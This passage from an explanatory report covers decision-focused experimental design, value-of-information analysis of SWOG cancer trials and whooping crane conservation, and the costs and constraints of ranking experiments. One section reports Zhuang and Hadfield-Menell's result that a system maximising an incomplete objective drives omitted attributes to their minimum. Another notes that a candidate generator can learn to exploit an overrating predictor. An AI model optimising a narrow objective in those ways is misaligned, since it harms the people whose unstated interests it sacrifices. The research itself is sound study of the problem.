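Here $\ell$ is the loss and $\pi$ is the rule. The right-hand side contains a single average, so the program can learn the rule by trial and error. It simulates a state of the world and an experiment, uses one network to choose the measurements and another to choose the action, scores the action with the loss, and adjusts both networks. If the second network learns a poor rule, the experiment looks less valuable than it is, which is the opposite of the error caused by too few simulations.

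People have to supply the loss and a simulator. In the main version, the loss must also change smoothly with the action, so that the program can calculate which way to adjust the networks. The paper compares the method with DAD and ALINE, two methods that maximize information gain. For a fair comparison, each of these has a separate action network trained on the same loss.

| Task | Action-BED | DAD | ALINE | Random measurements |
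|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate two hidden sources (squared error, hundredths) | 0.55 | 5.6 | 0.21 | 22.4 |
| Find the physical properties of a pendulum (squared error, thousandths) | 6.0 | 7.2 | 23.5 | 29.0 |
| The same for a double pendulum (squared error, ten-thousandths) | 1.11 | 2.10 | 11.21 | 20.0 |
| Recognize a handwritten digit from five small patches (accuracy) | 97.4% | 81.8% | 91.6% | 71.4% |

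ALINE performed best on the first task but used about two and a half times the computing time. On the double pendulum, DAD seems to have collected slightly more information than Action-BED, although the estimates overlap. Its errors were still nearly twice as large, apparently because the extra information was about something the loss did not reward.

The digit task gives a better idea of where the advantage comes from. DAD optimized for information about the whole image. A variant that optimized only for information about the digit's identity reached 95.1 per cent, which closed most of the gap while still using information gain rather than a stated loss. For a decision that depends on one clear question, it may be nearly enough for someone to name the right unknown.

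Two losses that seem to express the same goal can produce different results. On the hidden-source task, the researchers also trained Action-BED with a loss that puts more weight on reducing errors that are already small. This version usually located the sources more precisely, but its average squared error rose from 0.55 to 2.8 hundredths because it occasionally missed by a lot. That trade-off might be acceptable when looking for a leak, but probably not when aiming radiation at a tumour.

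This method never produces the revised probabilities that auditors would want to check. When the researchers paired the design network from one training run with the action network from another, performance fell substantially, because an action network learns to use information implicit in the measurements chosen by the design network it was trained with. An auditor can still test the whole system on simulated cases where the truth is known, but cannot change the decision part alone to see how the ranking changes.

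Most of these results come from simulations in which the program's model of the world was correct, and the losses measure errors in estimates or labels, not harm to patients. Tom Rainforth of Oxford co-wrote *Action-BED*, *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* and *TestBED*, so the further support *TestBED* offers for Action-BED is not independent. Kerrigan and colleagues also found that a well-tuned fixed plan, which ignores incoming results, did surprisingly well on several popular test problems. They suspect that those problems are poor tests for distinguishing good methods from mediocre ones.

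### Keeping the predictor separate

The method in *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* saves time by restricting the losses people can state. The loss must be a weight times a *Bregman divergence*, a family of measures of error that includes squared error and the logarithmic score. For these losses the best action is always a weighted average, so the program can compute it with a formula instead of searching. With squared error, for example, the loss that remains after the best action is a weighted variance. The weights represent how much each outcome matters, and users can set them by hand, derive them from a model of costs, or work them out by asking people about their preferences.

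In one experiment, the program had to learn a curve. It began with three measurements and chose 25 more. The weighted loss penalized errors more where the curve was high.

| How the program chose measurements | Ordinary squared error | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.92 | 343 |
| To reduce ordinary error | 0.34 | 107 |
| To reduce weighted error | 1.59 | 72 |

Each method did best on the loss it was designed to reduce. But choosing measurements to reduce the weighted error led to a larger ordinary error than choosing them at random. A hospital that states the wrong priorities could therefore do worse than one that picks its experiments at random.

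This comparison is with a method that reduces variance. The paper compares against information gain separately, on three classification problems where two classes counted fifty times as much as the rest, and the weighted version did better on the weighted loss. In a test on house prices, the alternative loss penalized overestimates much more than underestimates, and each method again did better on its own loss, often by a factor of about ten. The program evaluates only the next measurement at each step, so it can miss pairs of experiments that are valuable together.

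In GoBOED, the method introduced in *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (Go, Qian and Yoon, 2026), the user states a loss to minimize, the conditions that the chosen action must meet, and how certain it must be to meet them. The researchers train a network on simulations to update beliefs after any possible observation, then freeze it. A standard optimization program then finds the action with the lowest loss that meets the conditions. This is close to the four-step design, because changing the loss does not require retraining the network. However, the loss must be convex, roughly shaped like a bowl with no separate dips, which excludes many real decisions.

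In the epidemic example, health officials can count infections on one of the first fifteen days of an outbreak. They then choose quarantine rates that keep the economic cost low while giving at least a 90 per cent chance that infections decline. Counting on day 5 gives the highest information gain, but for choosing quarantine rates, any day from about 7 to 11 is nearly as good as the best.

In the second example, doctors can take one blood sample within 24 hours of giving a drug. They then look for the smallest dose that reaches the target concentration with at least 80 per cent probability. Sampling at hour 17 gives the most information. Any time from hour 15 to hour 23 is about equally good for choosing the dose, though the later hours are slightly better. Hour 17 is in that range, so doctors who maximized information and ignored the decision would have lost little.

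Evaluating a single day in the epidemic example took about 387 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, so all fifteen would take just over an hour and a half. At that rate, ranking a thousand candidates would take four and a half days. The drug example took only 5 to 16 seconds per candidate. A shortcut that moves step by step towards better designs needed only three to five evaluations. It works because times lie on a scale, which is not true of a list containing a blood test, a survey and a trial in mice.

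### When many experiments are nearly as good

Go and colleagues attribute the wide ranges to the many unknowns that don't affect the decision. They prove this when the conditions depend on only some combinations of the unknowns. Learning about anything else then doesn't affect the program's choice of experiment. In a simpler example, a sensor must find a source on a map, but only the source's north-south position matters for the decision. Information gain peaks sharply when the sensor is at the centre of the map, but positions across a broad east-west band are about equally useful for the decision.

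A small error in the specification tends to cause only a small loss. If every estimated net value is within 2 points of the truth, the top-ranked experiment can be at most 4 points worse than the best one. The loss reaches 4 only if the program overestimates the top-ranked experiment by 2 and underestimates the best one by 2. Slightly wrong utilities tend to change the order only between experiments whose values were close. A hospital that set $w$ at 200 when 230 was right would run test E instead of test S and lose only 2 points, provided it used 230 when deciding about the drug.

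But the ranges in the GoBOED examples are probably wider than those in a typical list. Counting infections on day 8 gives much the same data as counting them on day 9, so the two options are probably similar in value. Tests E and S answer different questions, so their values can be far apart. Go and colleagues also judge "near-optimal" by the shape of the curves and set no threshold for acceptable loss.

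The curves may also be flatter because of how the researchers treated simulated cases in which no quarantine rate or dose met the conditions. They assigned these cases the average cost of the cases in which one did, and left a better penalty to future work. The calculation therefore doesn't penalize an observation time that often leaves officials with no acceptable option. A health authority would want to set its own cost for that outcome, and it would surely be higher than the average.

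### Why the top of a long list disappoints

When experiments are nearly tied, picking the wrong one loses little value, but it is easy to overestimate the one picked. The experiment with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose value was overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. It occurs even when each estimate, taken on its own, is as likely to be too low as too high.

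Suppose that every candidate is worth 10 points before costs, and that the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate will average about 18 in a list of ten and about 26 in a list of a thousand. If each experiment costs 15 points, the hospital will run the top one from the longer list expecting to gain 11, but it will lose 5. The order does no harm here because all the candidates are equal, but the hospital shouldn't run any of them.

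The usual correction pulls each estimate towards the average for experiments of its kind, and pulls harder when the estimate is less reliable:

$$\text{corrected value} = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\text{estimate} - m)$$

Here $m$ is the average true value of such experiments, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of their true values, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors in the estimate. Suppose $m$ is 10 and $\tau$ is 5. An experiment with an estimate of 30 and a $\sigma$ of 5 is corrected to 20. One with an estimate of 34 and a $\sigma$ of 10 is corrected to 14.8, so it now ranks below the first. The hospital doesn't have to state any new preferences for this correction. Once the utilities are fixed, $m$ and $\tau$ are facts about experiments, and an AI could estimate them from past ones.

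The problem is worst when an AI also generates the candidates. A committee might list ten experiments its members already think sensible, but a generator can list a hundred thousand. If designers train the generator to produce high-scoring experiments, as Bengio and colleagues proposed, it will learn to produce the kinds that the predictor overrates. The formula does not correct for this, because it assumes that the predictor's error on a candidate does not depend on how the candidate got onto the list.

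The remedy depends on the source of the errors. If the program ran too few simulations, it can run fresh ones for the top twenty candidates and discard the old estimates. This won't help if the predictor is wrong about some kind of experiment, since the new simulations will repeat the mistake. A second predictor trained on different data might catch it. The hospital can also record what happens after it runs the top-ranked tests. If the predicted rate was that one in five would change the hospital's decision, and only one in twenty does, the values at the top of the list are too high.

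## How have people fared when they had to supply the inputs?

Few research funders write anything like the hospital's full specification. Minelli and Baio (2015) write in *Value of Information* that experts and other interested parties mostly set research priorities by consensus, with little formal assessment of value for money. But analysts in health research and wildlife conservation have sometimes worked with the people making a decision to express it in numbers. Two of these attempts, one with a network that runs cancer trials and one with the manager of a wildlife refuge, are documented in enough detail to show who supplied each number.

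### Putting a value on a clinical trial

Health economists usually measure health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poor health counts for less. For a trial that compares a new treatment with an old one, analysts estimate how many QALYs the average future patient would gain if doctors had the result. They multiply this by a sum of money per QALY and subtract any increase in the cost of treatment, which gives a value per patient, $v$. The net value of the trial is then

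$$\text{net value} = v \sum_{t=d+1}^{T} \frac{N}{(1+r)^t} - c$$

Here $N$ is the number of patients who face the choice each year, $d$ is the number of years until the trial reports, $T$ is the time horizon in years, and $c$ is the cost of the trial. The discount rate $r$ makes later benefits count for less.

Suppose a trial's result would gain the average patient 0.02 QALYs, worth $2,000 at $100,000 per QALY, and add $500 to the cost of treatment, for a net value of $1,500 per patient. With 5,000 patients a year, three years until the result, a ten-year horizon and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits come to about $43 million. If the trial costs $30 million, it is worth running. With a seven-year horizon, the benefits fall to about $26 million because only four years' patients benefit, and the trial is not worth running.

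Analysts can look up the number of patients. *Image-guided navigation for locally advanced primary and locally recurrent rectal cancer* used Dutch records, which gave 1,384 new cases a year of one condition and 250 of the other. The same gain per patient therefore counts more than five times as much for the more common condition. The horizon, which *Cost-effectiveness of direct surgery versus preoperative octreotide therapy* defines as the effective lifetime of the treatments, is harder to supply because nobody knows beforehand when something better will replace them. The sum per QALY is a preference about how much money to give up for a year of health.

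Some official guidance now calls for parts of this calculation. The *Revised methods guide for economic evaluation studies of health technologies in Portugal* (2026) covers submissions for public funding of treatments. Each submission must list, in a single table, the further evidence that could be valuable when the decision comes up for review, and support the list with a quantitative analysis of uncertainty. The *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* (2026) is for researchers deciding whether to test a method of running trials again. The evidence on such methods is so thin that researchers applying the five earlier criteria would hardly ever conclude that they should stop, so the update adds a sixth criterion based on value of information.

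### Eight cancer trials in hindsight

SWOG is a publicly funded network that designs and runs cancer trials in the United States. Its specialist committees propose trials, and its executive committee scores the proposals and sends the best ones to the National Cancer Institute. Bennette, Veenstra and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Evaluation of an Approach to Using Value of Information Analyses*, first tried the method on nine proposals that the executive committee had already judged between 2008 and 2013. It worked for all but one, which compared drug treatments for early breast cancer. Those treatments were likely to differ in their effect on quality of life, but the trial's main measure was survival, and the analysts had no way to convert one into the other.

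Bennette (2015) reports in her doctoral dissertation, *Prioritizing research*, that once the procedure was working, one researcher needed four to five hours per proposal, mostly to search the literature for suitable values and check them with clinicians. The chairs of the specialist committees took less than ten minutes per proposal to confirm the main inputs. These figures exclude the work of developing the method and explaining it to SWOG's members, about 200 of whom took part in meetings, conference calls or training.

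The proposals supplied the treatments, the main outcome, the number of patients and the expected results of standard treatment, but none contained usable evidence of how likely the new treatment was to work. The analysts therefore used the record of past cancer trials to give every new treatment a 60 per cent chance of being at least as good as the standard one and a 25 per cent chance of being at least as good as its proposers hoped. The chairs found this reasonable, but it meant that the ranking did not reflect any reason to think one treatment more likely to succeed than another.

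The analysts also chose a ten-year horizon, a 3 per cent discount rate and a value of $100,000 per QALY. For six proposals, they used published studies to convert a delay in the disease into extra years of life. They assumed that doctors would adopt a new treatment once it was at least 80 per cent likely to be more effective, because SWOG's members felt that a trial would not be justified beyond that point.

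The members disagreed about what counted as valuable. A slight majority thought SWOG should pursue the greatest improvement in health regardless of cost. Some added that drug prices were outside SWOG's control and often unknown before a trial. A slightly smaller group called it "naïve and shortsighted" to ignore costs. Members who studied rare cancers objected that multiplying by the number of patients would always favour common cancers. The analysts left both disputes open. They reported health benefits and treatment costs separately, and gave every figure both per patient and for the whole population.

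The first two columns of figures in the table below come from Bennette. The last column shows them recalculated at $150,000 per QALY. The simulated doctors decide by health benefits alone, so the higher sum per QALY doesn't change their choices, and the dollar value of the health benefits rises by half.

| Proposed trial | Health benefits only ($bn) | Minus treatment costs ($bn) | The same at $150,000 per QALY ($bn) |
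|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder cancer, more extensive surgery | 3.3 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Prostate cancer | 1.0 | −4.2 | −3.7 |
| Stomach cancer | 0.5 | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 2.1 | −1.9 | −0.9 |
| Colorectal cancer | 1.1 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Metastatic breast cancer | 6.6 | −0.7 | 2.6 |
| Breast cancer, HER2-negative | 4.3 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Breast cancer, high-risk | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The metastatic breast cancer trial ranks first on health benefits alone. When treatment costs are included, its value is negative at $100,000 per QALY and positive above roughly $110,000, and the trial ties for second place at $150,000. The surgical trial does well whenever costs are included because it adds little to them.

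Five of these values are negative because the simulated doctors adopt whatever works better, regardless of price, instead of choosing the option with the highest expected net benefit. The calculation counts the price, and a successful trial can lead doctors to spend more on a drug than its health benefits are worth at the chosen rate.

Bennette's dissertation also examines an input that doesn't depend on preferences, the chance that a trial will recruit enough patients to answer its question. Of 787 trials in the national network, 145 had recruited less than half of their target. She built a model that predicts the risk of poor recruitment from facts known before a trial starts, such as the number of other trials competing for the same patients. Given one trial that failed to recruit enough patients and one that succeeded, the model assigns the higher risk to the one that failed about 73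 per cent of the time. An AI could presumably make such forecasts too.

### Did the figures change the committee's ranking?

*Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* (Carlson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) tested the method on live decisions between February 2015 and December 2016. Members of SWOG's executive committee scored nine new proposals from 1 (best) to 5, saw the estimates, and then scored the proposals again. The values in this table include treatment costs.

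| Proposed trial | Value per patient ($) | Value for all patients ($bn) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach | −70,840 | −1.1 | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| Breast, 276 patients | 157,673 | 2.4 | 2.75 | 2.88 |
| Pancreas | 13,033 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.83 |
| Breast, 60 patients | −6,502 | −0.033 | 2.88 | 3.38 |
| Breast, 1,000 patients | −28,497 | −0.067 | 2.50 | 2.56 |
| Bladder | 28,422 | 2.4 | 2.75 | 2.50 |
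| Colorectal, 86 patients | −66,106 | −1.1 | 2.22 | 2.50 |
| Colorectal, 102 patients | −14,654 | −2.1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Cancer of unknown origin | 292,360 | 16.4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Eight of the nine scores changed after the committee saw the value estimates. The bladder trial rose to joint first place, and the stomach trial fell from joint second to seventh. But the trial with by far the highest estimated value had the worst score both before and after, and one of the colorectal trials stayed at or near the top despite an estimated value of minus $1.1 billion. No proposal moved between approval and rejection.

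Carlson and colleagues report that the rankings differed significantly, with a P value of 0.03. Running the test they name on the published scores gives the same P value, and seven of the eight changes were for the worse. The test therefore shows that the committee marked more harshly the second time. It could have done so without changing the order of the proposals, so the result is weaker evidence of a change in ranking than the P value suggests. No comparison group scored the proposals twice without seeing the estimates, so some of the change may have come from scoring them again. Carlson and colleagues also found no association between a proposal's estimated value and the change in its score.

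The committee may have had good reasons to depart from the estimates. It also judges whether a trial is scientifically sound, can recruit patients, and would compete for them with SWOG's other trials.

The estimates also depended on choices that the committee had not made. The second colorectal trial ranks sixth of nine by value per patient and last by value for all patients. The bladder trial and the breast trial with 276 patients are tied at $2.4 billion over ten years. Over fifteen years, with the same numbers of patients and the same discounting, the bladder trial would be worth about $4.9 billion and the breast trial about $4.5 billion, because the bladder trial would inform the treatment of more than six times as many patients each year.

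SWOG's clinicians had difficulty saying how uncertain they were about a new treatment. To help them, the analysts sent out a survey that included historical success rates as a guide. They surveyed the whole specialist committee because the people who had proposed the trial were likely to be optimistic. The analysts could also fall back on the historical rates alone.

Of the twelve committee members who answered a survey at the end, five supported adding the estimates to the review process, five were neutral and two were opposed. Among the nine who answered both surveys, the average importance they gave to a trial's economic value rose from 3.8 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Taking part may therefore have changed the preferences the estimates were supposed to serve. Carlson and colleagues add that committees in an earlier British pilot found such results interesting but did not change their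 decisions.

### Why the cranes were not breeding

Since 2001, conservationists have released captive-bred whooping cranes in the eastern United States to establish a new migratory population. The adults survived well but rarely bred successfully. Up to the spring of 2009, chicks hatched in three of the 41 nests with eggs, and only one chick lived long enough to fly. Most of the other nests failed because the parents abandoned them for unknown reasons.

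Runge, Converse and Lyons held a four-day workshop with crane experts and the manager of the refuge in Wisconsin where the birds nest (*Which uncertainty?*, 2011). With their guidance, the manager named four objectives: more breeding pairs, more young per pair, better adult survival and better body condition before migration. To weight the objectives, the experts imagined all four at their worst predicted levels, then scored how much they would want each to go from its worst level to its best. The number of young per pair received 60 per cent of the weight. The experts were answering on behalf of the people in charge of the cranes, so the weights were not strictly the manager's own.

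The experts thought of 34 possible causes and kept eight. They divided points among these by how likely they thought each was. Swarms of black flies came first with 29 per cent of the points, followed by too little food at the refuge with 23 per cent. Disturbance by people got 10 per cent. The group also drew up seven strategies, including killing the flies, restoring meadows to provide more food, keeping people away from nests, and swapping the cranes' eggs for eggs closer to hatching. Another was to stop salvaging eggs, which meant taking them from nests that looked abandoned.

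Ten experts then predicted how each strategy would affect each objective if each hypothesis were true. Each expert made 224 predictions and could revise them over three rounds. Given what they knew, restoring meadows was the best choice, scoring 0.590 on a combined scale from 0 to 1. Learning the true cause first would raise the expected score by about 20 per cent, to 0.707.

Finding out whether black flies were to blame accounted for 54 per cent of that improvement, and finding out about human disturbance accounted for another 32 per cent. The food hypothesis accounted for less than 1 per cent, although the experts thought it more than twice as likely as disturbance. If food was the problem, the refuge should restore meadows, which it would do even without knowing this. A ranking by information gain would have put a test of the food hypothesis second, at 0.77 bits, compared with 0.47 bits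 for disturbance.

The experts' preferences made little difference. Each expert's weights led to restoring meadows. If all the weight were on the number of young, black flies would still rank first, with about half of the improvement, and disturbance second, with about a quarter.

A few of the predictions mattered much more. The experts rated ending egg salvage as the best response to black flies, scoring it 0.589 against 0.425 for killing the flies. Runge and colleagues had expected the opposite and suspected the experts were tired or had misunderstood something. If the experts had rated ending egg salvage no higher than killing the flies, testing the black fly hypothesis would have lost about three-quarters of its value, and testing for human disturbance would have ranked first. The value of testing for disturbance depends just as heavily on the experts' high score for swapping eggs, and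 Runge and colleagues could not explain parts of that score either.

The refuge could also learn by trying a strategy and watching the birds. Restoring meadows was the best strategy for the cranes but would reveal little about the cause. To learn the most, the staff should kill flies if they could measure the results very precisely, and stop salvaging eggs if they couldn't.

The analysis left out the costs of research and management. Runge and colleagues thought whooping cranes were important enough that the information was clearly worth its price, but they did not ask the manager how much money an improvement from 0.590 to 0.707 was worth. He therefore had a ranking of uncertainties but did not know the net value of resolving any of them. *Prioritizing uncertainties to improve management of a reintroduction program* (2020), a later chapter on the same birds, reports that the causes of their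 poor breeding were still substantially uncertain in 2015, so experts refined the hypotheses and made new predictions.

### Who supplied which numbers?

| Input | Cancer trials | Whooping cranes |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The treatments compared in each proposal | Seven strategies from the managers and experts |
| Value of outcomes | A conventional sum per QALY, chosen by the analysts | Weights from the experts, on the managers' behalf |
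| Probabilities | Historical success rates, or a survey of clinicians | The experts |
| Effects of each action | The analysts, from proposals and published studies | The experts, with 224 predictions each |
| Costs | Treatment costs, which many members wanted left out | Left out |
| Time horizon | Ten years, chosen by the analysts | Average results over the ten years after a strategy was in place |

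In both cases, people readily supplied actions and objectives. Forecasts were harder to supply, and many more were needed. The crane experts gave four weights and 224 predictions, and the suspicious answers were in the predictions. SWOG's clinicians had trouble with probabilities but had strong views on whether drug prices should count. An AI that made the forecasts would therefore take over most of the work without deciding what people want.

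An AI could save much of this time. At four and a half hours per proposal, one researcher would need more than two years to prepare a thousand candidates. If an AI prepared them and a specialist checked each one for ten minutes, the checking would take about a month. But ten minutes may not be enough. SWOG's chairs had only a few inputs to check, for proposals they already knew, and the odd predictions about the cranes remained after three rounds of review by the people who had made them.

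The cases are weaker evidence that people can supply preferences. SWOG's members never agreed on what to count, and the analysts avoided the problem by reporting several figures. People can compare those figures side by side, but a ranker cannot turn them into a single order. The dollar value per QALY came from convention. The same group of researchers used $100,000 in the study of past proposals and cited $150,000 as a common threshold in the later pilot. That difference would have moved one trial from below zero to second place.

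Published analyses in other areas show similar sensitivity. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies*, a 2026 review, found only three studies and assessed them against a 28-item reporting standard for this kind of analysis. In one, on a treatment for six Irish children a year with leukaemia, the value of removing all uncertainty rose from about €314,000 to €1.15 million when the analysts varied the treatment's price. Reporting has been less consistent in conservation. For *Using the value of information to improve conservation decision making*, Bolam, Grainger and colleagues (2019) started from 1,225 papers and could not tell whether or how the analyses they reviewed had informed management.

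Both detailed cases were also much narrower than open research. Each SWOG proposal named the treatments that doctors would later choose between, and the method could not easily handle trials without a comparison group. The refuge manager put aside his duties to wetlands, other wildlife and visitors so the group could work on the cranes alone. Even within a narrow decision, the best experiment can depend on practical limits such as the budget. Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld (2026), in *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes*, find that when the next step depends on a significance test, a pilot trial with a small enough budget should recruit from a single uniform group, while one with a large budget should recruit a representative sample.

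The analysts could give each new cancer drug a 60 per cent chance of being at least as good as the old one only because researchers had reviewed trials going back to 1955. A new kind of experiment has no comparable record, and a chemist with a new class of compounds may also have no list of later actions and no count of the people affected.

Open research also serves many decisions. SWOG could use the same monetary value per QALY for every proposal because all its trials aim to improve patients' health, and the refuge could use one set of weights because every hypothesis concerned the same birds. A funder choosing between a cancer trial and a crane study would have to decide how many young cranes are worth a year of healthy life.

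## What goes wrong when costs and constraints are written down?

The crane analysis left out costs, and SWOG's members could not agree on whether drug prices counted. People have to settle such questions before a ranker starts, because it needs the costs and constraints in writing.

### What does an experiment cost?

In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) counts more than money in the cost of an experiment. He includes the time it takes, the equipment it occupies, the samples and reagents it uses up, the chance that it fails, and the risks to safety and the environment. When an experiment fails, scientists can lose far more than the money needed to repeat it. A scientist who operates on rats, interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026), said that one mistake could lose him ten hours of surgery and the months he had spent training the animal.

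| Kind of cost | Natural unit | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Dollars | The principal or its funder |
| Time | Days until the result | The principal, and anyone waiting for its decision |
| Occupied equipment | Machine-hours | Whoever would have used the machine |
| Scarce samples or volunteers | Samples, eligible patients | Later researchers |
| Harm to subjects | Injuries, by severity | Participants or animals |
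| Accidents | Probability and size of the damage | Staff and neighbours |
| Waste and emissions | Tonnes | The public |
| Misuse of the result | Probability and size of the damage | Possibly anyone |

Misuse is an unusual cost because it comes from the information itself. A result that helps a hospital choose an antidote might also help someone else choose a poison. The net-value formula counts only the improvement in the principal's decision, so the harm from the other person's better decision has to be included as a cost.

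An AI could forecast many of these amounts, but adding them up requires exchange rates. Suppose test E occupies the hospital's only scanner for two weeks and test S uses up ten stored tissue samples. With $w$ at 60, the tests are worth 34 and 10.5 points before subtracting the value of these resources. If a week of the scanner is worth 10 points and a sample 0.5, test E nets 14 and test S nets 5.5. If the figures are 14 and 0.2, test E nets 6 and test S nets 8.5, so test S ranks first. The scanner's calendar would show which other study has to wait, but someone still has to say how much that study matters compared with this one.

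Some researchers doubt that such rates always exist. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to weigh the expected benefit of testing a hypothesis against its financial and material cost, but add that not all outcomes can be measured on a common scale. King likes Bayesian design because it compares costs, risks and scientific value in one framework, though he also writes that experiments can have consequences that no simple scalar reward can represent.

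A hospital that refuses to state the rates still implies limits on them whenever it picks a test. If it runs test E, it acts as though two weeks of the scanner are worth at most 23.5 points more than ten samples. Its next choice may imply that the difference is more than 23.5 points, which would suggest that it has no stable rate. The ranker can flag the conflict but has no factual basis for resolving it.

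### Costs that nobody lists

A cost missing from the specification counts as zero. Suppose the hospital lists a cost of 5 for each drug test. Test E then nets 29 and ranks first. If harm to participants brings its true cost to 30, test S should rank first, as the earlier calculation with those costs showed. The correct order changes once test E's true cost passes 28.5.

If the missing cost is the same for every test, the ranking doesn't change, but it may still mislead the hospital. For example, if both tests cost 7 points more than listed, test E still ranks first, but test S has a net value of −1.5 points and isn't worth running.

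Omitting a cost does the most damage when whatever incurs that cost also makes the experiment look good. Suppose a program proposes three versions of test E, which take one, two or three biopsies from each participant and have error rates of one in ten, one in twenty and one in fifty. Each biopsy costs 1 point in money and another 4 in pain and risk.

| Biopsies per participant | Value before costs | Net value, counting money only | Net value, counting harm as well |
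|---|---|---|---|
| One | 26.5 | 25.5 | 21.5 |
| Two | 30.25 | 28.25 | 20.25 |
| Three | 32.5 | 29.5 | 17.5 |

Leaving out the harm exactly reverses the order, so the version that hurts participants most comes first.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result about such omissions in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them, and the robot maximizes that objective. They assume that the person always prefers more of each attribute, that the attributes compete for limited resources, and that each has a lowest possible level.

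If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the robot's objective ends up at its lowest level. Otherwise the robot could reduce such an attribute further and use the freed resources to increase one that the objective includes.

How much this harms the person depends on how far the unmentioned attributes can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, the person's utility will eventually drop below any given level. This result holds if no attribute can grow or shrink without limit while the person's utility stays above a fixed level.

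Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of these four values. Because attention is limited, the squares of the values can't add up to more than 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system maximizes only revenue and engagement quality, each rises to about 7.1. Assuming the other two can't fall below zero, the total is then about 14. Total utility rises at first and then falls, so early results would look encouraging.

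This applies only partly to a ranking that people review. The ranker orders a finite list and doesn't keep optimizing the world, so one choice can do no more damage than the worst experiment on the list. The top experiment's hidden cost is also unusually high only if high hidden costs tend to accompany good listed scores, as with the biopsies. If the two are unrelated, the top experiment's hidden cost will be about average.

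People can also correct the specification. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that, at least in theory, a person who keeps updating a robot's objective benefits from the robot. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their paper among works that discuss limiting how hard a system optimizes. A committee that writes a short list of candidate experiments imposes such a limit without meaning to. Much of that protection disappears if a program generates the candidates and the hospital always runs the top-ranked one.

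### What price does a constraint imply?

A hospital that can't say how many points an injury to a participant is worth can still set a limit, such as a ban on any test with more than a 1 per cent chance of serious injury. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a limit like this keeps an attribute left out of the goal from falling as far as it otherwise could.

The limit still implies a minimum value for avoiding injury. Suppose that one version of test E is worth 34 points and has a 2 per cent chance of seriously injuring someone, while a gentler version is worth 26.5 points and has a 1 per cent chance. The limit rules out the first version, so the hospital gives up 7.5 points. A hospital that keeps to its limit is therefore acting as if avoiding the extra percentage point of risk were worth at least 7.5 points, and an auditor can ask whether it agrees with that valuation.

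Economists call the gain from loosening a limit by one unit its *shadow price*. For a budget $B$,

$$\text{shadow price} = V^*(B+1) - V^*(B)$$

where $V^*(B)$ is the highest total value of any set of experiments that together cost no more than $B$.

Suppose a hospital is considering three studies that inform unrelated decisions, so their values can be added. A scanning study is worth 40 points and costs $200,000. A survey is worth 30 points and a blood study 12, and each costs $100,000. With $200,000, the hospital should run the survey and the blood study, for 42 points. With $300,000, it should run the scanning study and the survey, for 70, and with $400,000 it can run all three, for 82. Another $100,000 is therefore worth 28 points when the budget is $200,000 and 12 when it is $300,000.

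Budgets often imply a price per point that nobody intended. If the hospital has the middle budget for these studies while another department spends $100,000 on a study worth 5 points, moving that money to the blood study would gain 7 points. The two departments are paying very different prices per point, possibly because their budgets date from different years.

A ranker could also report the value lost to a ban, which is the value of the best excluded experiment minus that of the best permitted one. This would help a hospital notice when a ban excludes far more than the hospital intended. But it would tempt people to reopen the ban whenever the loss looked large, and some bans exist to stop people from making that calculation case by case.

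A budget can also determine which facts people can discover. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) tests AI agents on simulated patient data and lets them buy experiments on proteins. An experiment on cells costs $150,000 and measures only the effect at a patient's first visit. An experiment in a living body costs $400,000 and measures the effect over five years. With $450,000, an agent can buy three of the cheaper experiments or one of the expensive ones. With $350,000, it could buy only experiments on cells, so it could not detect a delayed effect. The benchmark's designers chose the sums to represent different levels of access, not real costs. But a real funder who cut a budget by $100,000 could rule out one kind of discovery without knowing it.

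A limit on harm must specify whether it applies to each experiment or to a group of them. The filter that Bengio and colleagues proposed for dangerous experiments applies to one proposal at a time. If a hospital runs a hundred tests, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 63 per cent. Someone could also divide a study with a 5 per cent risk into five smaller ones that each pass the limit. To prevent both problems, the hospital could set a limit for the whole year and count each test's risk towards it. It would then have to decide how many points a test must be worth to justify using part of that limit.

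### Does the ban cover this experiment?

Many real rules, unlike the limits discussed so far, contain no numbers. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) proposes that any "irreversible intervention" started by an AI should need explicit human authorization. Read literally, this would cover any test that uses up a blood sample. A narrower reading might cover only actions such as releasing an organism into the wild. It is also unclear whether an AI has started an experiment if a person orders it because the AI ranked it first.

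Medical ethics has an older example in the principle of *clinical equipoise*. As Tomašev and colleagues describe it, researchers may randomly assign patients to treatments only when experts are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better. SWOG's members in effect put a number on this requirement when they set the limit at 80 per cent. But a fifty-fifty chance could mean that every expert is unsure, or that half are certain the drug works and the other half are certain it doesn't. Someone has to decide whether both cases count as genuine uncertainty, and who counts as an expert.

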